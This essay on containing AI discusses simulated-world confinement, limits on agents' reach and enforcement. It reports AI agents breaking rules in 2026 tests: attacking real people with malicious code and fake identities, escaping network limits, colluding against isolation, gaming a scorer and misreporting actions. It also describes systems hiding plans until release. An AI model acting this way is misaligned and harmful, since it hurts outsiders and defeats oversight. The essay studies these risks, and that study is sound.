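Turing's result applies only to machines with unlimited memory, and real computers have finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory and no new input has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it runs for more steps than that without stopping, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, it is therefore possible to decide whether any real machine will halt. In practice it is impossible, because even a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, far more than any computer could work through.

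Sawsan Haider has since combined the halting problem with other limits, including Gödel's incompleteness theorem, to argue that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. Haider defines complete control as full predictability of the system's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. Few people would expect that of any complicated machine, and preventing extinction does not require it. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, yet everybody uses phones. They doubt that we could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence. They may well be right, because that confidence comes from long experience with programs that were not trying to do anything, but the theorem does not support their doubt.

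Blocking a program's channels doesn't require deciding whether the program will do harm. Lampson set out to confine an arbitrary program without predicting its behaviour, and removing a network cable closes that channel whether or not the program halts. The proof's third step assumes that T can run without harming anyone because it is cut off from the outside world, so the proof itself requires that isolation can work. Computability therefore limits how well an automatic judge could decide what to let out once somebody wants an answer from the machine, but not how well the machine can be sealed.

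## Confining agents to a simulated world

An AI system alone on a sealed computer has almost nothing to act on. A simulated world gives it land, tools and neighbours that exist only as data on the computer running the simulation. The inhabitants can choose their own goals and build whatever they like, including weapons that copy themselves, and only their reach into the outside world is limited. Suppose researchers simulate a society of a million people, and one of the simulated people designs a self-copying microbe that kills everybody in the simulation. Nobody outside catches it, because the microbe is only data in a computer's memory.

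### Chalmers's virtual worlds

In 2010 Chalmers proposed that developers create the first advanced AI systems in virtual worlds and watch them from outside. He thought this safer than starting with robots, which could hurt people physically and would compete with them for space and energy. If the systems seemed benign, developers would open the world in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the systems bodies outside and access to their own code. If not, developers could keep them isolated. He suggested that developers might make this decision when the inhabitants start designing systems as intelligent as themselves.

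Developers could simulate physics in such detail that the inhabitants' minds arise from it, but this would take an enormous amount of computing. Or they could give the world simple physics and run the minds as separate programs, as video games do. Inhabitants of the simpler world could dissect their own bodies without finding anything that did their thinking, and Chalmers expects them to conclude that mind and body are separate. They would also find it hard to study and improve their own minds, which would help prevent a sudden jump in intelligence.

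Developers can also run the simulated world more slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, a plague that lasted a week inside the simulation would take 19 years to watch from outside. Observers would have plenty of time to react, but any useful result would also take a thousand times longer to arrive.

### Testing grounds, refuges and fallbacks

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad surveys how large simulations could help address catastrophes. Researchers could use them to test whether a new technology is one of Bostrom's black balls before anybody builds it. They could also run many versions of the twenty-first century and count how many end in nuclear war. Or they could place a possibly dangerous AI system in a simulated environment to find out whether it is safe to release, a proposal close to Chalmers's.

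A simulation could also serve as a refuge. After a disaster, people might live in cramped underground quarters but spend their days in a spacious virtual world until the surface was safe. Digital minds might wait on another planet and return to an Earth that had become uninhabitable for humans. If no humans were left by then, the digital minds would have outlived humanity, but the refuge would not have prevented human extinction. Saad adds that a busy galaxy of unconscious machines would arguably be as bad as extinction. Simulation could also be a fallback if travel to other stars proved impossible, since the solar system's resources might still support trillions of simulated minds with very good lives. These uses don't restrict a dangerous agent, so the case for confinement depends on using simulations as a testing ground.

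Confining people who already exist would be much harder. A living person's body stays outside the simulation and needs food, and copying someone's mind into it leaves the original person free. In one of Saad's imagined futures, engineered diseases make the outdoors so dangerous that humanity gradually moves into virtual worlds as digital minds. Even then, the inhabitants sometimes return in robot bodies to maintain the machines. Someone always has to be able to act outside, so not everyone can be confined.

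### What has to hold for the confinement to work

The simulated society is a safe place for a deadly replicator only if four conditions hold:

1. The inhabitants know nothing about the world outside.
2. Nothing they do can affect it directly.
3. What the observers see does not lead them to do harm.
4. The inhabitants cannot exploit the knowledge that they live in a simulation.

The first condition conflicts with realism. If the simulated world has its own invented chemistry, the recipe for the microbe is useless here. But researchers who want to learn about real epidemics have to include real chemistry and something like real human bodies, and a microbe that kills those bodies might kill ours. So a simulation's inventions become more dangerous as it becomes more informative. Even in an invented world, the inhabitants could infer things about the designers from the design. A society of language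 models trained on human writing, such as the simulated community of 25 ChatGPT agents that Saad mentions, fails this condition from the start.

The second condition is easier to meet for the microbe than for a computer worm. A simulated microbe cannot become a real one, but a program written inside the simulation is already a real program. If the inhabitants built computers and wrote a worm that exploited a fault in the software running their world, the worm could take over the real machine and copy itself from there. Chalmers would design the laws of the simulated world so that no action inside it could cause a leak. He calls this avoiding "red pills", after the pill that lets people out of the simulation in *The Matrix*. Cutting the machine's network connection would limit the damage if the design had a fault.

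The observers have watched a microbe kill a million simulated people, and the simulation's records show how to make it. The third condition fails as soon as somebody reads those instructions, even if nobody inside the simulation planned this. Saad gives a real case of a computer model quickly producing dangerous knowledge when set to look for it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used a model to find new drugs and normally penalised it for toxic ones. While preparing for a conference, the company rewarded toxicity instead. Within six hours the model had identified 40,000 molecules that it predicted would exceed a toxicity threshold based on one of the most toxic chemical weapons. Some were known weapons and others were new. The company saw no significant barrier to making them, and its researchers had worked in the field for decades without thinking about such misuse.

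The researchers could limit what they learn by having a program watch the society, delete every record and report only whether anyone survived. That report would warn them that something had gone wrong, but they could not ban the microbe or defend against it without learning what kind of thing it was. A description good enough for a ban would also help an attacker choose where to look. The simulation therefore has the same problem as any sealed system, since anything worth learning from it is a channel out of it.

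### Inhabitants who find out

The fourth condition matters because inhabitants can do experiments. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) describes one that tested whether our own world is simulated. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in a computer's memory. If the radiation were striking a simulator's machine in an outer reality, moving the computer within our world would not change the error rate. Moving it to an underground bunker greatly reduced the errors, which is evidence that their cause is in our world. Scientists in the simulated society could run the same test and might find that the bunker made no difference, which would be evidence that their world is simulated.

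An AI system that knew it was being tested could design the microbe privately, behave well until it was released, and then make the microbe outside. Saad considers putting the simulation inside another one, so that a system that escaped or was released would only enter the outer one. Its keepers could also reward or punish it after an unpredictable delay. The system could then never be sure that it had reached the real world, and might keep behaving well there because it feared being punished later, even though no punishment would come.

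How well this works depends on what the system stands to gain. Let q be the probability it gives to still being in a simulation, G its gain from an attack in the real world, and L its loss if the attack turns out to be simulated. It does best to hold back only if:

q × L > (1 − q) × G

If G is 1,000 times L, q must be above 99.9 per cent. A system that expects its keepers to delete it anyway has little to lose, so its L may be close to zero. Deterrence also spoils the test, since a system that behaves well because it might still be in a simulation reveals almost nothing about what it would do once it felt sure of being free.

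### If the inhabitants are conscious

So far the death of a million simulated people has counted as a safe result, but if those people are conscious, the researchers let a plague kill a million people so that they could observe its effects.

Philosophers disagree about whether simulated beings could be conscious, and Barry Dainton's *Natural evil* sets out the main positions. Functionalists hold that anything with the right causal organisation could be conscious, whatever it is made of, while John Searle ties human consciousness to the biology of the brain. Chalmers is closer to the functionalists, because he knows of no difference in principle between neurons and silicon that would explain why only neurons could produce consciousness. Dainton doubts that computing power is the obstacle, since some supercomputers already match common estimates of the brain's capacity.

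Saad thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that large simulations with conscious inhabitants will become feasible, provided that technological progress does not stop in the next century. If they do, he puts the chance that people run many of them without realising that the inhabitants are conscious at about 40 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 24 per cent chance of an unintended large-scale moral disaster. These are one philosopher's judgments, but others also take the possibility of conscious AI seriously. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, reports estimates of at least 4.5 per cent that conscious AI existed in 2025 and 50 per cent that it will exist by 2050.

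Ending the simulation might be as bad as the plague. Chalmers says switching off a world of conscious AI systems would be a form of genocide. Turchin and colleagues expect simulators with limited computing power to end a simulation as soon as it has served its purpose. If Chalmers is right, research projects that simulate conscious beings would then normally end in mass killing.

Stefano Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, asks when a benevolent builder could be excused for creating such a world. Builders control their creations more than parents control a child, and their responsibility grows with their power to predict and correct what happens. Gualeni thinks they might be justified if this was the first simulation in which anyone who mattered morally had appeared, or if they expected the knowledge to do enough good to outweigh the suffering. Ignorance excuses only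 the first run, but researchers would need many runs to learn much of what they want to know. If a society like the one in the example destroys itself 1 per cent of the time, 1,000 runs would produce about ten extinctions and ten million deaths.

Confinement may also wrong the inhabitants. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation based on brain scans of thousands of people. Her makers often trick her into believing she has escaped, and give her false opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes a bad choice, they erase her memory and adjust her mind. They also regularly erase her memory when she behaves well, in case she is forming a plan. One stage of this treatment lasts less than two years in the outside world, but Emma experiences it as about ten million years.

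Bradley and Saad describe ten ethical challenges in her story, including deception, suffering and wrongful destruction, and conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings. They do not claim that treating these beings ethically is impossible, but ethical treatment would be hard to combine with this kind of confinement, because the easiest way to meet the fourth condition is to deceive the inhabitants about where they are.

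### Consent, unconscious inhabitants and limits on suffering

Saad suggests that simulated tests could be ethically better than real ones if the participants can consent. That might work for volunteers who enter a virtual world for a time, but nobody can ask people who begin their lives there beforehand, and asking them later would reveal that they are in a simulation. Consent from the people whose scans were used to create Emma is not enough either, because she is a new person who has not consented herself.

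Researchers could instead try to use inhabitants that are not conscious and so cannot suffer. However, they have no reliable test for consciousness, and Gualeni quotes Bostrom's doubt that something could behave exactly like a human without having experiences. Some of the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that real goals or desires matter more to moral standing than subjective experience does. If they are right, inhabitants that are not conscious could still have moral standing, because the main attraction of this form of confinement is that its inhabitants pursue goals of their own.

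A third approach is to limit the harm. Researchers could weaken pain, or pause the simulation when the microbe escapes and keep the society in storage. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) recommends reversible changes, bounded systems and as little deletion as possible. Gualeni imagines builders with complete control who rewind their world and edit out the suffering, so that as far as its inhabitants know, they never experienced it. This probably would not undo the harm, just as a surgeon who operated without an anaesthetic and then gave the patient a drug to forget the pain would still have caused it.

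Stopping the simulation early is probably the best of these measures, because the researchers would still learn that somebody had released the microbe. Removing pain and fear would make the experiment less informative, since people who felt neither might take risks that real people would not.

### The conflict between safety and welfare

The same problem affects AI safety more widely. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examined it in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), their work identifies confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as, on the face of it, harms to an AI system that has welfare. All four are standard oversight tools, and a simulated testing ground might use them all. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) adds that many standard safety tests deceive the model about its situation.

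A measure that is harmful on the face of it may still be justified, as quarantine is. *AI Welfare Risks* calls the conflict between safety and AI welfare partial and proposes policies to reduce the harm. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process can reconcile rights for AI systems with the power to shut them down. For a simulated society, this might require an independent panel to hear the case before researchers shut the simulation down. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* warns against rewarding systems for showing distress or pleading for their own preservation, because such pleas would then be poor evidence of suffering.

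Treating confined agents badly could be dangerous. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that states resembling welfare would affect a system's behaviour whether or not the system had moral status, so safety researchers have their own reason to study them. Agents that regarded confinement as a harm might shield one another from their overseers, and in the simulated society they might help hide the microbe. However, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* says nobody has established such a link in current models.

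*Takeaways from the Eleos Conference on AI Consciousness* gives developers the rule "don't create systems you will need to shut down". The rule would protect both people and AI systems, but it is of little use for a testing ground, which developers need because they don't yet know which systems they will have to shut down.

### Simulated worlds in philosophy

Saad also discusses the conjecture that we see no other civilisations because advanced ones keep most of their activity inside simulations they have created, and so leave few signs for us to notice. The absence of visible civilisations is not evidence that confinement works, because we would also see none if they were rare or had died out. Even if the conjecture is true, a civilisation that stays inside a simulation by choice does not show us how to confine one that wants to leave.

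Dainton uses simulations to address the theological problem of why a good and all-powerful God would allow diseases and earthquakes. Believers often explain murder and war as the result of human free choice, and some have blamed natural disasters on the free choices of Satan. Dainton suggests that programmers could fill the same role. An advanced society may have freely chosen to create our world as a simulation with all its diseases, much as the designers of a violent video game choose its violence. This bears on the moral objection to confinement, since it makes whoever builds a simulated world responsible for the diseases in it. It is not evidence that confinement works, because it assumes that we live in a simulation and does not show that anything keeps us in.

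## Limiting what working AI agents can reach

People want AI agents to repair software, answer customers and order supplies, so most agents in use today are not sealed off or confined to a simulation. Operators can still restrict what these agents can affect. An agent that answers customers' emails doesn't need access to the company's bank account, and one that compares flights doesn't need permission to buy tickets. Operators can set such limits at any level of autonomy.

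A partial limit leaves a channel open but gives somebody a chance to refuse what an agent tries to do through it.

| Channel | Typical limit | Who can refuse, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | A list of approved sites | The operator, before a connection leaves its network |
| Accounts and payments | A separate account with a spending cap | The service, before it opens the account, or the bank, before it releases the money |
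| Laboratory services | Checks on orders and customers | The supplier, before it makes or ships anything |
| Robots | A fenced area and limits on speed and force | The site manager, before switching the robot on, or anyone nearby who can reach the emergency stop |
| Weapons | A rule that a person must authorise their use | The responsible officer, before the weapon is released |

The operator's limits are usually the easiest to get past, because the agent already works on the operator's computers, which may be misconfigured. A bank or a laboratory supplier has separate staff and computers, and can refuse a request without knowing anything about the agent behind it.

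### A DNA order

Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and an agent with an account could do the same. A careful supplier handles an order like this:

1. The customer submits a sequence and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. The supplier checks that the customer exists and has a legitimate use for the DNA.
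4. If either check raises a doubt, a biologist reviews the order and may ask for evidence, such as approval from the customer's safety committee.
5. The supplier ships the DNA, or refuses and perhaps informs the authorities.

The sequence check works the same way whether the order comes from a professor, a thief, an AI agent or someone an AI agent has persuaded. The customer check is weaker, because an agent using a real laboratory's account appears to be the laboratory.

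Screening DNA orders protects people only if nearly every supplier does it. A customer refused by one company can try another, and many countries don't legally require screening. False alarms could also lead reviewers to approve orders out of habit. If one order in 100,000 were dangerous and the software flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, reviewers would see about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Software that compares orders with known threats may also miss new ones. Even so, screening is one of the better limits, because a digital agent cannot release a pathogen that nobody has made. To get one made, it would have to go through a supplier or control a machine that makes DNA, which is a reason to restrict those machines as well.

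### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour to measure everything the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

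In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm. It stresses that no agent escaped, since the connection was open by design, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not finish the exercise within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules.

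Both organisations published follow-up reports in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case with simulated responses in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition helped a great deal, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for a limit that has to prevent a disaster.

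Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm a real person. Asking a model whether it understands its limits is therefore a poor way to find out whether it will keep to them. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. Every clearly invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model carry on.

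They then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Three newer Claude models did so in 1 per cent or less. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the newer Claude models more often suspected that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the responses it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have thought that no attack could hurt anybody.

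When the newer Claude models held back from attacking, they mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but Mythos 5 held back mostly because of practical barriers, such as failing to create the accounts it needed. Services that check new users may therefore have prevented attacks that the model's training did not. The same model would probably attack more often where accounts were easier to get.

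Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). AISI (2026) concluded in its October post that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

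### The attack on Hugging Face

AISI had left the connection open on purpose, but in other tests it was open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside partner misconfigured a test environment. By September Anthropic had counted four, and in all of them the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched its records, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, and found no other cases as severe.

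In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through the company's limits during difficult hacking tests of several models, which ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents gained internet access they were not supposed to have and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An unreleased research model was behind most of the activity. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

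OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their work, but the check they were trying to fool did not exist.

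Of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although Wijk and colleagues report that these agents recognised it was unethical and outside their task. A few agents refused, and OpenAI says that some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the investigation. Their counts are approximate because they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated also contained false records, because agents had found ways to misreport what they did.

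A partial limit is much weaker if agents can communicate. Suppose that a harmful request has to get past three checks, each of which independently misses 10 per cent of such requests. One request in 1,000 succeeds. If 700 agents make one attempt each, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one gets through, and it can then tell the rest how. Preventing agents from communicating is therefore itself a limit on reach. It can fail even when nobody intends the agents to cooperate, as happened in AISI's test, where one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

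OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agreed and said it might be the last one we get. But the conditions were unusual. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised its infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. This is good evidence that ordinary users face much less risk than the incident suggests, but developers often run their strongest models internally before these protections are in place. An internal OpenAI team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how much it mattered. OpenAI has since restricted internet access, built more isolated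 environments and paused some of its training.

The problem may be growing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want training to stop. Employees' fears are weaker evidence than a published investigation, but they support the same conclusion. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The events of July support this claim, since none of them required a public release.

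### Robots and agents at work

Meanwhile, people are giving AI systems more reach into the physical world. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Those models are built for robots, but general-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested several general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

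A robot that fails four times in ten is too unreliable to work as a soldier or a laboratory technician, and packing parts in a factory is much easier than working in an unfamiliar building. The result still matters because robots no longer need a specially built model. A model that a company already uses for email could also run its warehouse machines, so one compromised agent could affect both. The simplest protection is to give the robot its own safety system, with speed and force limits that the model cannot change and an emergency stop that cuts the power directly.

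Most agents get their reach from ordinary office tools, and people tend to expand their permissions for convenience. When an agent stops because it can't open a file, somebody might grant it access to the whole drive so that it won't stop again. AISI, for example, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

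Operators could go further and let permissions expire. If an agent gains one new permission a week and nobody removes any, it has 52 after a year. If each permission lapses after four weeks unless somebody renews it, the agent usually has about four. Renewals take some working time, and people may renew everything without looking, but any permission they forget about lapses, which makes the agent safer.

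Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) similarly advises companies to limit the tools and data each agent can use, and to decide beforehand when a person must approve an action. The framework is voluntary, so its main value is as a standard that customers and insurers could ask for.

### Human control of weapons

The usual proposal for weapons is that a human must make the decision to use them. The United States and China have both endorsed this in some form, but they have put less in writing than their leaders have said. According to the White House's written account, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in November 2024. The affirmation covered only that decision and set up no inspections.

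Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement.

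The difference matters because "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approves a mission in which software then picks hundreds of targets. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows either in the right circumstances. An officer's power to refuse also does little good without time and independent information, both of which people had during the false alarm of 1980.

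### Helpers and remote damage

An agent that cannot do something itself may find a person to do it. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI tools to run malicious code. The attempts failed, and one person who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. But a willing or paid helper already has a bank account and passes identity checks, so limits based on what is being done are harder to evade than limits based on who is doing it. Screening DNA orders can catch a dangerous sequence whoever places the order, but a $500 payment looks the same whatever it is for. Restrictions on an agent's money and accounts are therefore weak when it has a willing accomplice.

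Denying an agent robots and weapons also doesn't keep it from causing physical harm, because computers already control much of the world's machinery. AISI tests models' hacking ability on a simulated network called "Cooling Tower". *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* describes the exercise as an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs equipment in factories and power stations.

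Success in a simulation means that network access can amount to physical access, though it does not show that an attack on a real plant would succeed, and wrecking even a hundred plants would not kill everyone. Owners of dangerous machinery can disconnect its controls from the internet or fit mechanical safeguards, such as a valve that opens under pressure whatever command the computer sends. These measures also protect against human attackers, and they don't depend on the agent's operator taking precautions.

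## Who would enforce the restrictions

Most restrictions need someone to impose them on agents that would rather not have them, although some, such as a mechanical valve that protects a power station, work without anyone's consent. An enforcer strong enough to restrict every powerful agent would also be dangerous.

### The enforcement regress

The difficulty takes four steps:

1. To restrict every powerful agent, an enforcer must be able to detect and overpower any of them.
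2. Nobody else can then overpower the enforcer.
3. The means to defeat every powerful agent could probably also kill everyone, so the enforcer is itself a powerful agent.
4. If every powerful agent needs an enforcer, this one does too, and so does the next.

A world government would fit this description. Bostrom suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons of its own in case a state secretly rebuilt its arsenal. A company with AI systems far ahead of everyone else's might be able to find and stop dangerous rivals, but only its own managers and staff could stop the company. Bengio and colleagues require a supervising AI, or guardrail, to be at least as capable as the system it checks, so the guardrail for the world's most capable AI could be just as dangerous. They would avoid this by building a guardrail without goals. If that worked, the guardrail wouldn't need another one to check it, though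 people would still have to decide what it blocks.

The third step does not always hold, because an enforcer can have the power to refuse without the power to attack. A DNA supplier can stop an order for a pathogen without owning a weapon, and a bank can freeze an account without being able to kill anyone. The regress therefore counts strongly against a single enforcer with general powers, but only weakly against many bodies that each control something a dangerous agent needs.

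A general enforcer would be safer if several independent bodies had to agree before it acted. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three do is only one in 1,000. But requiring agreement also makes enforcement less reliable. If each body responds correctly to a real emergency 90 per cent of the time, all three do so only 73 per cent of the time. The bodies' failures might also not be independent, because a coup or a shared software fault could affect all three at once.

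Enforcers could also inspect one another, so that none of them needs an overseer above it. American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, although no authority stood above both countries. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Mutual inspection works only while neither side can win before the other responds. AI supervisors might also cooperate with the systems they are supposed to check, so using copies of the same model for both jobs would be risky.

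An enforcer's narrow mandate does little good if it is only a written rule. A world police force ordered to deal only with engineered pathogens could still use its cameras and weapons for something else. A mandate is much safer if the enforcer lacks the means to exceed it. For example, inspectors who can measure a data centre's electricity use, but can't read its files or send in troops, would not have the means to run a dictatorship.

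### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers a far more powerful enforcer. If individuals could each cause a catastrophe, he thinks states might need preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who began preparing one. He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", named after a design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate. It works like this:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions.
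2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby.
3. If a program detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to an officer at a monitoring station.
4. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit.

People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts. People and programs monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately.

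Bostrom calculates that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks it would probably save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. But the $140 is an assumption, and the number of officers would depend on how often the software raised an alarm. If an officer spent five minutes on each case, the system would need about 330,000 full-time officers if it flagged each person once a year, and 17 million if it flagged everyone once a week.

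Without universal monitoring, a government might instead detain people on weak evidence. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean about 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Surveillance could help enforce a limit on choice, technology or reach, but it would not restrain the states that operated it. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to ban a dangerous weapon and inspect every country for it. Surveillance and global governance are both needed when one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent acts that nearly everybody rejects and to resolve conflicts that would devastate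 civilisation. But it doesn't require that power to be legitimate, so it would be consistent with one dominant superpower imposing the system on everyone else.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious before building a surveillance system. States lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and disarmed only to a limited extent, although they did agree to protect the ozone layer. A blogger might explain how to misuse a new biological discovery within days of its publication, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a dictatorship that someone only has to switch on.

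### Permanent tyranny

A world dictatorship would not be extinction, but if it lasted forever it would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that uniting the world against such threats could be more dangerous than the threats themselves. In Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian state can last only if it solves the problem of succession. While freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which may destroy their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this choice. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that its subjects also could not "vote with their feet", because they would have nowhere to go.

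Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He acknowledged in Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork. The estimate averages over futures with and without a world government, so it understates the risk of creating one. Suppose lasting totalitarianism could arise only through a world government. If the chance of a world government were 10 per cent, Caplan's figure would imply that half of world governments become lastingly totalitarian. If the chance were 50 per cent, it would imply that a tenth do.

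AI could make such a regime last by removing the problem of succession. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains that an AI system need not age or die, that it can preserve complicated values without copying errors, and that its operators may be able to reset it if its goals change. A government that relied on such systems to make and enforce its laws might never have to change its values.

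Bostrom shares many of these worries. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* concedes that Bostrom gives only a reason in favour of surveillance, not an overall recommendation, but rejects even that narrower claim.

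Bostrom thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one during a crisis. He suggests a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, and each official sees only the information they need. This would be an improvement, but a government that controlled all the parties could get around it.

Whether surveillance is worth the risk of tyranny depends on how large the risk of extinction is. Suppose surveillance would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but add a 5 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, this is an improvement. If surveillance would only cut the risk of extinction from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the same system would make things worse. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to settle the matter, which is a good reason to prefer enforcement that people can reverse.

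### Competition and the future nobody chose

Without a central enforcer, competition could undo restrictions that almost everyone wanted. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

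Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent such a future:

- A world government could forbid practices that give an unfair or unwanted advantage.
- States or other groups could coordinate closely enough to do the same without one.
- Defence could be so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its competitors.

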